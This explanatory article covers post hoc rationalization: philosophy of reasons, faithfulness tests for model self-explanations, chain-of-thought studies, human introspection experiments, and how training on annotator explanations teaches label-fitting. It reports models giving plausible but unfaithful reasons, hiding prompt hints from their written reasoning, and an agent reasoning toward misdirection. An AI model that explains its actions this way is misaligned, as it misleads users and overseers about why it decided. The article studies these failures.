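# Post hoc rationalization when AI models are trained to explain their actions in familiar human terms

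## What separates a real reason from a rationalization?

Post hoc rationalization is giving a reason that fits an action but had no part in producing it. Psychologists have documented it in people since at least the 1970s, and AI researchers have more recently looked for it in large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents. A model that refuses a request can usually give a reason, often a value such as honesty or a numbered rule from its developer. Developers often train models to explain themselves in these familiar terms, but a well-phrased explanation is little evidence that the value or rule contributed to the refusal.

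In an invented case, an online shop uses a language model to handle refund requests. A customer asks for 240 dollars back on a damaged coat, and the model declines, citing "fairness to other customers". In fact, the model declines every request above 200 dollars, and nothing else about the request matters. "Fairness" here is a label, a familiar human word or phrase for a reason, attached to an action. The explanation the model writes is its stated reason, which is also a citation because it names a value. The operative cause is the feature that made a difference to the decision, in this case the amount.

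A stated reason is plausible if a human reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it correctly reports something that caused the decision. The assistant's reason is plausible but unfaithful. "Your claim is over 200 dollars" would have been faithful, though the customer might have liked it less. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, show how easily an explanation can have one property without the other. If engineers add a component that explains a model's decisions, and train it on explanations written by people, its explanations will tend to be convincing but may not describe how the model decided. When a judge relies on such an explanation for a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, a convincing but false explanation may be the worst possible outcome.

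*Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a problem has one natural solution and the model is competent, the explanation a person would expect may also be the true one. This can happen even if the model has no insight into itself. It is harder to tell a real reason from a rationalization when the model could have reached the same action in several ways, as when it refuses a refund.

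### Having a reason and acting for it

The philosopher Donald Davidson wrote in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the opening essay of his collection *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), that a person can have a reason for an action and perform the action, "yet this reason not be the reason why he did it". He borrowed an example from another philosopher, A. I. Melden, about a driver who raises his arm as he approaches a turn. The driver knows he ought to signal and that raising an arm is the way to do it. He therefore has a reason to raise his arm, but that may not be why he raised it, since he might have been waving to a friend.

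What is missing is the "because". On Davidson's account, the primary reason for an action has two parts: a favourable attitude toward actions of some kind, and a belief that this action is of that kind. For someone to act for that reason, the pair must cause the action. (Confusingly, he calls any explanation of this sort a "rationalization", with no hint of pretence.)

The refund assistant could be in the driver's position. Perhaps paying this customer would be unfair to others whom the shop has turned away. Philosophers distinguish normative reasons, which favour or justify an action, from motivating reasons, which guide the person acting; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* starts from that division. The unfairness that the assistant cites could be a normative reason to refuse the refund without being its motivating reason. A customer who confirms that the refusal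 was fair has therefore not learned why the assistant refused.

Causation is not quite enough either. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, discusses a later example of Davidson's in which a climber is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and knows that letting go would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so badly that his grip loosens. His want and his belief caused the movement, yet he never chose to let go. A reason has to cause the action "in the right way", and it has proved hard to say what that means. Suppose the customer's message contains the word "unfair", and a crude filter declines every message containing it. A word about fairness caused the refusal, but nobody would say that the shop declined for the sake of fairness.

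Capraru writes in *Why are people often rational?* that most philosophers since 1963 have accepted the causal view, although several have built non-causal accounts that Capraru thinks meet Davidson's challenge. Capraru defends the causal view on different grounds, arguing that people often do what they have reason to do, and that this would be an enormous coincidence if their reasons didn't cause their actions. That argument is much weaker for the reasons a language model states, because training alone can make its stated reasons match its actions well.

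### The causal test

The distinction needs a test, and the usual one is simple to describe. Change one feature of the case, keep everything else the same, and see whether the action becomes more or less likely. Write *x* for the original case, *x′* for the same case with only feature *F* changed, and *a* for the action. Then *F* is operative in *x* if

P(*a* | *x*) ≠ P(*a* | *x′*)

The test uses probabilities because models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce different decisions. For example, the assistant might decline the 240-dollar claim 98 times in 100, but decline only 3 times in 100 when the claim is for 180 dollars and the coat and complaint are the same. If the claim is again for 240 dollars, but the file now shows that the shop has paid every other claim for this defect in full, the assistant might still decline 98 times in 100. In that case,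 the operative reason is the amount rather than fairness.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness (2026)* compares a feature's effect on the decision with the stated reason, using two yes-or-no values. Influence, *I*, equals 1 if changing the feature alters the decision. Mention, *M*, equals 1 if the explanation cites the feature. A faithful explanation has *M* = 1 exactly when *I* = 1. The refund assistant's explanation fails on both features because it omits the amount, which affected the decision (*I* = 1, *M* = 0), and cites fairness, which did not (*I* = 0, *M* = 1). *Walk the Talk? (2025)* uses a graded measure, where a faithful model cites concepts with large effects often and concepts with negligible effects rarely.

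Real models sometimes fail much as the assistant does. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve into the men, contrary to that principle. One pair of answers could be a fluke, though Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question. Such failures were not typical. Across 18 models, explanations removed 11 to 37 percent of the errors that observer language models made when predicting a model's decisions on similar cases. Roughly 5 to 15 percent of explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction.

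The test can miss a reason when another sufficient reason is present, a limitation Siegel and colleagues acknowledge in their own version. Suppose the assistant also declines anything bought more than 30 days ago, and the coat is two months old. Changing only the price or only the date makes no difference, because the other is still enough for the assistant to decline the claim. To show that both matter, the test has to change them together.

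### How models learn to give reasons

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts the next word well across a vast body of text. In much of the later training, the model imitates a more selective set of examples. People or a stronger model write good replies, and training makes similar replies more probable. One such reply might decline a refund and include a sentence about fairness.

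Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, uses replies that the model writes itself. A person, a program or another model scores each reply, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. The score can depend on whether an answer is correct, on which of two replies people prefer, or on the explanation. Many models also learn this way to write a long chain of thought, which is text written as reasoning before the final answer.

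A constitution, which some developers call a model specification, is a document stating the values or rules that a developer trains a model to follow. Developers can use it to write training examples or to score the model's replies. In both cases, the model can learn to associate the document's vocabulary with particular actions.

### Lies, confabulations and late explanations

Several different failings can produce the same sentence about fairness. Suppose the shop had written the 200-dollar limit into the assistant's instructions, and the assistant cited fairness to hide it. That would be a lie, because the assistant would have made a false statement in order to deceive. *From Hallucination to Scheming (2026)*, a classification of deception in language models, places innocent-sounding explanations that mask hidden instructions under "strategic" deception, which requires a goal, and post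 hoc rationalizations under "behavioral" deception, which doesn't require one.

Confabulation, a term from neuropsychology, is a false account of one's own reasons given without intent to deceive. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success (2026)* recounts that patients with certain brain lesions explain their behaviour fluently but wrongly, and believe what they say. Healthy people do something similar in some experiments. The assistant would do the equivalent if it had picked up a limit in training that no instruction mentions and, when asked for a reason, produced the sort of sentence that usually accompanies a refusal. Both cases involve a false account and no aim to mislead, but the comparison is only partial because it is contested whether a model believes anything.

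*From Plausible to Actionable (2026)* argues that real introspection by a model is unlikely, because the model generates its explanations by the same process as its answers, without access to information about that process. Mayne and colleagues found slight evidence to the contrary. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations were a better guide to its behaviour, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points on their measure. This small advantage suggests that a model explaining itself can draw on something that an outside model lacks.

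Motivated reasoning is the fault of arguing toward a conclusion one already favors. *Trilemma (2026)*, a study of AI agents that must balance honesty, confidentiality and getting a task done, contains an example. Two workers had privately refused to work with a third, who could do only one of the tasks. The agent considered claiming that one of the two was well suited to a different task. In its reasoning, it first called this a contradiction but ended by judging the framing defensible. About half of the runs that ended in misdirection showed motivated reasoning, either about the original claim or about an easier question the agent had substituted for it.

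An explanation given after an action can still be true. A clerk who compares a claim with a limit, declines it, and then says "it was over the limit" has told the truth. An explanation is a post hoc rationalization only if the action was already settled on other grounds and the speaker built the reason to fit. *FaithCoT-Bench (2025)* defines post hoc rationalization in models as reasoning steps constructed to rationalize a predetermined answer. Under that definition, the steps can come before the answer in the model's written output.

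### Causal and explanatory faithfulness

Researchers distinguish models that predict and then explain from models that explain and then predict. Models that use a chain of thought belong to the second group, but that order is not a reason to trust their explanations more, because reasoning written before an answer can still conceal where the answer came from. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 centimetres, and the prompt contains a false hint that the total is 32. The model may work through Pythagoras's theorem correctly, write 32 at the end, and never mention the hint.

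Reasoning is causally faithful if the written text affects the action, and explanatorily faithful if the text correctly reports what affected the action. *Faithfulness as Information Flow (2026)* represents causal faithfulness as a path from prompt to chain of thought to answer (P → C → A), with an unfaithful shortcut (P → A) that bypasses the text. One check is to alter C and see whether A changes. The framework also requires completeness, meaning that the chain of thought captures all the information in the prompt that bears on the answer. A chain of thought that passes the first check can still omit some of this information.

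Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, found cases where a model's written reasoning affected its answer without disclosing what had influenced it, and cases of the reverse. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, and measured the model's confidence in its final answer after each step of reasoning. In some smaller models trained to imitate a stronger one's reasoning, confidence in the hinted answer rose as the text went on, so the reasoning was influencing the answer, but the text never acknowledged the hint. In models trained to reason by reward, confidence in the hinted answer was high from the start and barely moved. This was true even when the text openly credited the hint, so those accurate explanations apparently had little effect on the answer. The experiment covers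 only two kinds of hint and doesn't show how often either pattern occurs in ordinary use.

The refund assistant would fit the first pattern if a claim over 200 dollars caused it to write three paragraphs about fairness, and those paragraphs caused it to refuse the refund. If the paragraphs were deleted, it would pay the customer. An engineer who tested only whether the text affected the decision would pass the assistant, but the customer still wouldn't know that the amount decided the case. The forum post *post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* credits the writer nostalgebraist with the general point that the path from question to reasoning to answer is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness.

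Researchers disagree about how much an honest explanation may leave out. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that some explanations that seem unfaithful are only incomplete, and that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a planted hint. Barez and colleagues accept that an explanation need not list every internal computation, but they require it to identify all the causally important factors. The refund citation fails even by a lenient standard, because it omits the one fact that decided the matter and substitutes something else.

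### What a good rationale earns

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) is about language models that explain people's decisions, but its strict standard is also relevant to an assistant whose explanations of its own actions read well. Under this standard, a model deserves credit for prediction if it forecasts choices accurately, and for generating rationales if readers find its accounts coherent and psychologically informed. Credit for explaining a decision requires evidence that the account tracks what produced or shaped the decision, and success at both prediction and generating rationales doesn't provide that evidence.

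An explanation can be tested by comparing it with those from simpler systems, such as a narrator that sees only the finished decision and writes a suitable reason for it, or one that developers have tuned to please human judges. If either would score as well in an evaluation, the evaluation cannot show that anything has been explained. Wang gives the example of a model that predicts how people gamble and attributes their choices to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. To support that explanation, the researchers would have to vary something that matters specifically to loss aversion, such as the reference point from which people count gains and losses, and show that the explanation still holds where rival ones fail.

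Wang treats a model's faithfulness to its own computation as a separate question, but the standard also applies easily to it. Suppose the shop's manager reads 500 refusals and rates the explanations clear and apt. A second model, given only the refusals, could have written equally good explanations. The ratings are evidence that the assistant writes good rationales, which may be useful if the shop wants polite letters, but they are not evidence about fairness.

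One objection is that this holds machines to a standard that people don't meet, since people's accounts of their decisions are also selective and sometimes made up afterwards. Wang sees this as a reason for caution, because psychologists don't assume that people's explanations reveal the causes of their decisions either. They treat these explanations as data whose value depends on how they were produced.

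## How accurately do people report why they acted?

Psychologists usually test people's explanations by influencing their behaviour and then asking why they acted as they did, so the experimenter already knows at least part of the true answer. People do badly on these tests when the influence is something they would never think of as a reason, such as where an item lies on a table. They do much better when they choose between options whose features are all visible, though the best evidence for that is recent and comes from a single task.

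### Influences that people don't mention

In the most famous of these experiments, interviewers posing as consumer researchers showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports that nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone said no when asked directly whether it could have affected their choice. The researchers found the effect by accident while trying to influence people with the smell of the stockings, which made no difference. They suspect that people followed a shopper's habit of waiting to choose until they have seen everything, which favours the last item.

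In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words before answering apparently unrelated questions. Learning the pair "ocean" and "moon" was meant to make "Tide" come to mind when the researchers later asked for the name of a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the frequency of the intended answers rose from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, their mother used it, or they liked the box.

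People also credit influences that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The cut made no detectable difference to how moving readers found the passage, but 86 percent of those who had read the description said it had made the passage more moving.

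In an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931, some people overlooked a hint that had helped them and credited one that hadn't. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people got stuck, Maier wandered past and set a cord moving, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third said that the moving cord had helped. Some participants had earlier seen a different hint, a weight twirling on a cord, which Maier had shown to be useless. All of them credited the twirling weight and denied that the moving cord had helped.

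Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge limits to their studies. They picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Some of the reasons people gave may also have been true, because a cue can influence some people and not others. If a cue raises the share of people who give an answer from 10 to 20 percent, about half of those who give it would have done so anyway, and for them "my mother uses Tide" may be correct.

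Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, called the review of earlier research selective and argued that the new data could reflect demand characteristics, the cues in an experiment that suggest to participants what answer the experimenter wants. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosopher's reply to the stocking experiment, objects that the researchers expected introspection to reveal something it can't. On this view, people can observe themselves deciding, but the stockings' position influenced that process without being part of it.

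That objection has some force. A shopper might really have compared the weave and thought the last pair finer because it came last. "The weave" would then be an honest report of her thinking, but it would still fail the counterfactual test of changing one feature at a time. The weave was the same in every pair, and she would probably have chosen a different pair if her favourite had been at the other end of the table.

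### Reasons for choices that nobody made

The neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described an extreme case in the 1970s. To treat a patient's epilepsy, surgeons had cut the fibres joining the two halves of his brain, so that each half received only what appeared on the opposite side of his view. The left half controlled his speech. The researchers showed the left half a chicken's claw and the right half a snowy scene, then asked him to point to pictures that went with what he had seen. His right hand chose a chicken, and his left hand, which the right half controlled, chose a shovel. When they asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

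The snow had prompted him to choose the shovel, but the half of his brain that produced the explanation had no information about the snow. Gazzaniga later proposed that everyone's left hemisphere contains an "interpreter" that makes up explanations for behaviour that started elsewhere. However, very few people have had this operation, and it removes a connection that everyone else has. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* describes generalizing from these patients to ordinary people as an extrapolation.

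In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues at Lund University in Sweden used a card trick to test how ordinary people explain their choices. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a concealed second card to hand over the rejected face, then asked participants why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13 percent) at the time. Including swaps they claimed afterwards to have noticed, the total was no more than 26 percent. They were no more likely to notice a swap when the two faces looked very different.

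The participants then explained choices that they hadn't made. Three raters, who didn't know which explanations followed a swap, scored them for emotion, detail and confidence, and the scores didn't differ from those for explanations of real choices. Some participants cited features that only the substituted face had. For example, a man might pick a blonde woman, be shown a dark-haired one, and explain that he prefers dark hair. A reason like that can't have contributed to the choice. A few explanations instead fitted only the face the person had originally picked, so some trace of the original reason had survived in those cases.

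Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that interviews after the experiment had ruled out the possibility that people noticed but were too embarrassed to say so. Those interviews are the only evidence on that point, and they have the same weakness as all self-report.

*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) tested how well people know their own minds on moral questions, rather than on strangers' faces. The researchers stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate, from 1 to 9, how much they agreed with 12 moral statements. About half rated general principles, and the rest rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor email to fight terrorism. Some of the statements were on a lightly glued slip of paper. When a participant folded the page back, the slip stuck to the clipboard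 and exposed the opposite statements next to the same ratings, so someone who had strongly opposed the monitoring now appeared to have strongly favoured it.

The experimenter asked participants to read out and explain three answers, two of which had been reversed in this way. Sixty-nine percent accepted at least one reversal. Raters who read the transcripts without knowing the original answers judged that 53 percent of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their earlier view at least once. Participants corrected reversals more often when they had stronger opinions on the statement, but they still accepted about a third of the reversals when their original answer was at the end of the scale. People who described their moral convictions as strong corrected reversals no more often than anyone else.

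Participants in both experiments were explaining what looked like a record of their own choice, and they had good reason to trust it. The experiments therefore show that people can give a detailed and confident reason that they never acted on, but not how often this happens when nobody has tampered with the record. Johansson and colleagues mention the "radical" possibility that confabulation is the norm and truthful reporting the exception, but they don't claim to have shown it.

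Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, describe choice blindness as replicated across a variety of domains, though they note many open questions. The Lund group repeated the effect with jam and tea, *Choice blindness in financial decision making* extended it to investments and pensions, and a 2026 study tested for it in both human annotators and language models.

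The psychologist Jonathan Haidt reached a similar view of moral reasons. Around 2000, he and two colleagues told students about a brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, with contraception and no ill effects. Most students called it wrong. The interviewer then disputed each reason they offered, pointing out, for example, that the couple could not have had a child. Many students gave up their reasons but kept their verdict, and some said they couldn't explain it but knew it was wrong. Haidt called this "moral dumbfounding". In a 2001 article, "The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail", he argued that moral judgments usually come from quick intuitions and that people construct their reasoning afterwards, largely to persuade others.

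The dumbfounding study never appeared in a journal, and psychologists dispute its interpretation. Edward Royzman and colleagues argued in 2015 that many participants don't believe that the siblings came to no harm. If so, these participants do have a reason for their judgment, but it is one the interviewer has told them to disregard. Other psychologists have since reproduced the basic pattern, in which people keep a judgment they can't defend.

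The Lund survey also complicates Haidt's account. Hall and colleagues think their result supports the idea that people come up with moral arguments after the fact. But if a gut feeling had produced each original answer, the reversed statement should have felt wrong, and for many people it evidently didn't.

### Where the reasons come from

People readily explain why they acted. Nisbett and Wilson propose that they do this by relying on general theories about what causes what, rather than on a memory of the actual cause. In their hypothetical example, a man is asked why he enjoyed a party. He considers why people in general enjoy parties, instead of examining how his own enjoyment came about, and thinks of a common explanation in his culture, that they like the other guests. He checks this against what he knows, perhaps recalling that none of his worst enemies were there. He then reports that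 he liked the people, and this process feels to him like introspection.

When their culture has no ready explanation, people look for a cause that seems to fit the outcome. For example, a large effect seems to need a large cause. Insomniacs tended to blame their poor sleep on stress or chronic anxiety and overlook an overheated room.

Most of these theories are sound. Drivers, for example, generally do stop because the light has changed. But people go wrong when they apply a sound theory to an action that had a different cause. The same process can therefore produce both true and false reasons, so feeling certain of a reason is a poor guide to whether it is true.

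If people explain their actions using shared theories, outsiders who know only the basic facts should offer the same reasons and make the same mistakes. We wouldn't expect this from a simple failure of memory. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested the prediction with a long file about a woman applying for a job at a crisis centre. They varied five details: whether she was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee during the interview or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Participants rated her on four qualities and then said how much each detail had affected each rating. A separate group of observers, who never saw the file, answered questions such as how much knowing that someone was attractive would affect their liking for that person.

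| Quality rated | Match between participants' reports and observers' guesses | Match between participants' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The figures are correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. Participants knew what had affected their ratings of intelligence but had essentially no idea what had affected the other three. Observers were about as accurate as participants on all four ratings, scoring 0.98 on intelligence. Nisbett and Wilson's explanation is that everyone learns which facts ought to bear on intelligence, whereas the influences on liking someone are less obvious. For example, people tend to rate someone more favourably when they expect to meet that person.

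Given the observers' results, the 0.94 is evidence only that the participants shared a good theory, not that they had excellent self-knowledge. Nisbett and Wilson therefore suggest a stricter definition of awareness, under which a person's report must be more accurate than that of an observer who has only a general description of the case. Mayne and colleagues applied much the same standard to language models when they replaced a model's explanations with those of other models.

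Each correlation is rough because it compares group averages for only five facts, and an average can hide individuals who knew what had swayed them. Critics who replied in the same journal in 1978 reanalysed this experiment and found clear evidence that participants had some access to their own mental processes. Adair and Spinner object to treating agreement with observers as evidence against self-knowledge. A participant might remember what influenced her and an observer might guess it correctly, so their answers would match. Agreement on wrong answers is harder to explain this way, which makes the three lower rows of the table stronger evidence against self-knowledge than the first.

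### Acceptable reasons

Well before these experiments, the sociologist C. Wright Mills proposed in a 1940 article, "Situated Actions and Vocabularies of Motive", that motives are words people use to answer questions about their conduct, rather than inner forces that drive it. A motive is adequate if it satisfies whoever is asking. Each social setting has its own vocabulary, so an explanation that is accepted in a business meeting may sound odd or shameful in a church. Children learn the vocabulary along with the behaviour, as adults tell them what they are doing and why they should or shouldn't do it.

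Marvin Scott and Stanford Lyman developed the idea in "Accounts" (1968), which is about what people say when someone challenges their behaviour. They distinguish excuses, in which a person admits that the act was bad but denies full responsibility, from justifications, in which the person accepts responsibility but denies that the act was bad. A human clerk who refuses a refund might say "the system won't let me", which is an excuse, or "it would be unfair to other customers", which is a justification. Whether the customer accepts either explanation depends on what people in that setting consider reasonable, and the customer can accept it without knowing whether it is true.

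These are conceptual essays rather than experiments, and they don't show how often such accounts are false. But they help explain why Nisbett and Wilson's participants and observers gave the same reasons, since both groups had learned them from the same society. Mills also saw that acceptable reasons can affect what people do, even when those reasons aren't what made the action attractive. People ask themselves beforehand what they could say if they did a certain thing, and may drop the plan if they can't think of a good answer.

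### When people get it right

Nisbett and Wilson thought people accurately report why they acted or felt as they did when the real cause is easy to notice and seems plausible, and there are few other plausible causes. If a stranger walks up and hits someone, for example, the victim will know why he dislikes the stranger. Nisbett and Wilson also expected people who work by explicit rules to do well. They cite studies of clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, whose estimates of how they weighed different facts at least partly matched their actual judgments. But they add that these professionals might have been repeating rules they learned in training.

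In "Verbal Reports as Data" (1980), Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon proposed a different way to separate good reports from bad ones, based on whether the information was in the person's short-term memory, and so in their attention, when they reported it. Someone who multiplies 36 by 24 while thinking aloud can state each intermediate result because it is in mind at that moment. If an experimenter later asks why they chose a particular method, or asks about something they never attended to, they have to infer an answer. On this view, the stocking study is weak evidence about thinking aloud, because it asked people after the event about an influence they hadn't noticed. Nisbett and Wilson themselves say they didn't test people who had been interrupted in mid-thought or coached in introspection.

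The strongest recent evidence of self-knowledge comes from choices that involve several features. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to make 100 choices between pairs of rental homes, each described by nine features such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much each feature had mattered, and the researchers estimated from the choices how much weight each person had really given it. They ran the study twice with homes and once with films.

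The average correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two homes studies and 0.57 for films. When the researchers described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, the average prediction was 0.44, and only three predicted 0.80 or higher. Some of this accuracy was easy to achieve, since about half the participants in the homes studies based their decision on a single feature and had only to name it. Excluding people who used only one feature lowered the averages only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People were less accurate in describing their method, such as whether they had weighed all the features they used equally. Between 35 and 47 percent described it correctly, compared with about 17 percent expected by chance.

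Morris and colleagues also tested observers, showing each one all of one participant's choices and paying a bonus for accurate answers about how that person had decided. The observers did fairly well, but the participants themselves were more accurate, with correlations 0.17 higher for homes and 0.25 higher for films. This contradicts Nisbett and Wilson's claim that observers do as well as the person concerned, and these observers had far more information than those in 1977. Morris and colleagues think introspection is the most likely source of the advantage, but they can't rule out that participants drew on other private knowledge, such as memories of past choices.

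The rest of the result is easier to reconcile with Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 paper. Participants saw every feature in a table, and each was a sensible reason for choosing a home. Nisbett and Wilson expected accurate reports under those conditions. The researchers had also told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and they did not introduce an influence as unlikely as an item's position on a table. Morris and colleagues suggest trying something similar next, by using subtle visual cues to shift people's choices and seeing whether they can report the change.

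Individuals' accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and their ratings of their own insight didn't predict it. Studies of other decisions have found weaker results. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, found an average correlation of only 0.39 between how important parents said a feature was and how much it affected their choices. That figure compares different parents on one feature at a time, whereas the homes study compared features within one person, so the gap between the two results may be smaller than it looks. Even so, about 16 percent of the parents' choices would have changed if they had followed their stated weights.

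### False reasons that become true

Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, argues that the purpose of rationalization is to produce reasons that may guide later actions, even though they played no part in the original one. People do many things from instinct, habit or social convention, without reasoning. When they invent the beliefs and desires that would have made such an action sensible, and then adopt them, they turn the knowledge implicit in that behavior into something they can reason with.

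Cushman's simplest example is an infant who crawls to the edge of a drop and pulls back by instinct, without believing that heights are dangerous. If the infant then concludes that they are, it has misunderstood why it pulled back but learned something true that it can use in other situations. Cushman calls such a reason a useful fiction. Similarly, a clerk who turns down late claims out of habit, and explains this as fairness, might begin to ask whether other decisions are fair. Fairness would then be the real reason for some of the clerk's later decisions, even though it wasn't the reason for the earlier refusals.

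The argument assumes that the original action was a good one. Cushman gives the example of a person who wants cookies, believes they are in the kitchen, and walks into the living room by mistake. If she rationalizes the mistake, she will conclude either that the cookies are in the living room or that she never wanted any, and she will be worse off than before. Cushman claims that rationalization is beneficial on average because instincts, habits and customs usually contain some hard-won information.

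Cushman's argument also depends on people adopting the reasons they invent. He cites an experiment in which researchers tricked people into believing they had made a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations, such as Greece and Thailand. Those who thought they had chosen Greece came to like it more. He also relies on research into cognitive dissonance, the theory that people feel discomfort when their actions conflict with their attitudes, and change their attitudes to relieve it.

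Vaidis and colleagues (2024) cast doubt on one classic part of that research. They had 39 laboratories ask nearly 4,900 people to write short essays, most of them arguing against the writer's own opinion. Dissonance theory predicts that people will shift toward the essay's position mainly when they feel they wrote it freely, but feeling free made no significant difference. People who had argued against their own opinion still ended up closer to the essay's position than people who had written about something neutral. Cushman's argument depends more on that shift than on dissonance being its cause.

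Some psychologists who commented on Cushman's article doubted that better beliefs are the main benefit of rationalizing. They suggested that it helps people chiefly by making them predictable, and so more attractive to cooperate with. Someone who publicly gives fairness as a reason tells others what to expect, and is likely to hear complaints if the next decision seems unfair.

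## How can training teach the expected label without the cause?

Developers often teach a model to explain its decisions by training it on explanations that human annotators wrote for similar decisions. The annotators usually knew which decision was right but knew nothing about how the model would reach it. Imitating their explanations can lead to label-fitting, in which the model learns to predict the label people would attach to an action, without any link from the label to the action's cause. The same training can also produce a real link, depending on what the annotators write, when they write it and how the model's parts are connected.

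### What annotators see and write

For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) hired online workers to explain the answers to a standard language task, which is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. In one example, the first sentence describes an adult holding a stick, and the second describes an adult walking away empty-handed. The worker saw both sentences and the correct answer, "contradiction", then highlighted the words that seemed essential and wrote that someone holding a stick is using their hands, so they aren't empty-handed. More than 6,000 workers did this for over half a million pairs of sentences.

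An explanation like this gives a reason the answer is correct. It can't describe how the model chose the answer, because the researchers hadn't trained the model yet. They then trained a network with one part that chose an answer and another that wrote an explanation. During training, the second part always received the correct answer, even when the first part would have chosen a different one. That part had to explain the network's own answers only when the researchers tested it.

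The network chose correctly about 84 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as a similar network trained without explanations. The researchers then graded its explanations for 80 correct answers, giving partial credit for incomplete ones, and found only about 35 percent correct. Evidently the network could answer correctly without having what it needed to explain the answer.

In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) used a single language model to write an answer and then a reason for it. Given a negative film review, it might write "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". The researchers showed raters the review, the model's answer and its explanation, and asked whether the explanation supported the answer. Raters can judge this without knowing how the model decided. Narang and colleagues acknowledged that the model might make up a reasonable-sounding explanation.

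### What the loss rewards

Training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss, which falls as the model gives higher probability to the text in its training examples. For a case *x*, an action *a* and a stated reason *r*, the usual loss is

−log p(*a* | *x*) − λ log p(*r* | *x*, *a*)

The first term is small when the model gives high probability to the right action. The second is small when the model gives high probability to the annotator's reason, given the case and that action. λ sets the weight of the reason relative to the action. Camburu and colleagues gave the action a weight of 0.6 and the explanation 0.4, which is equivalent to a λ of two thirds.

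If λ is 1, the two terms add up to −log p(*a*, *r* | *x*), the ordinary loss for predicting a text that states an action and then a reason. Label-fitting can therefore happen whenever a model learns to imitate replies that state a decision and then justify it, even without a special method for training explanations.

Write *q*(*r* | *x*, *a*) for the probability that an annotator who sees case *x* and action *a* writes reason *r*. Averaged over many annotators, and leaving out λ, the second term equals

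H(*q*) + D(*q* ‖ *p*)

Here H(*q*) measures how much the annotators vary among themselves, which the model can't change. D(*q* ‖ *p*) measures how far the model's reasons are from theirs, and is zero when the model gives each reason exactly as often as they do. Neither quantity depends on what selected *a*. Two models might refuse the same refund claims, one because of the amount and the other because paying would be unfair to other customers. If they give the same explanations with the same probabilities, their losses are equal, so the loss can't favour the honest one.

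The second term can still change how a model decides, because choosing and explaining often use some of the same weights. Learning to write good reasons may improve the features the model uses to act. But this would be a side effect of the training, and a low loss is not evidence that it has happened.

### 360 refusals out of 400

Suppose the online shop trains its assistant on 400 refused claims, all for more than 200 dollars. Annotators read each file after the decision and label 360 refusals "fairness" and 40 "no receipt". A model that writes "fairness" after every refusal agrees with them 90 percent of the time. It only needs to detect that it has just refused. It doesn't need to represent how the shop treated other customers or anything else that bears on fairness.

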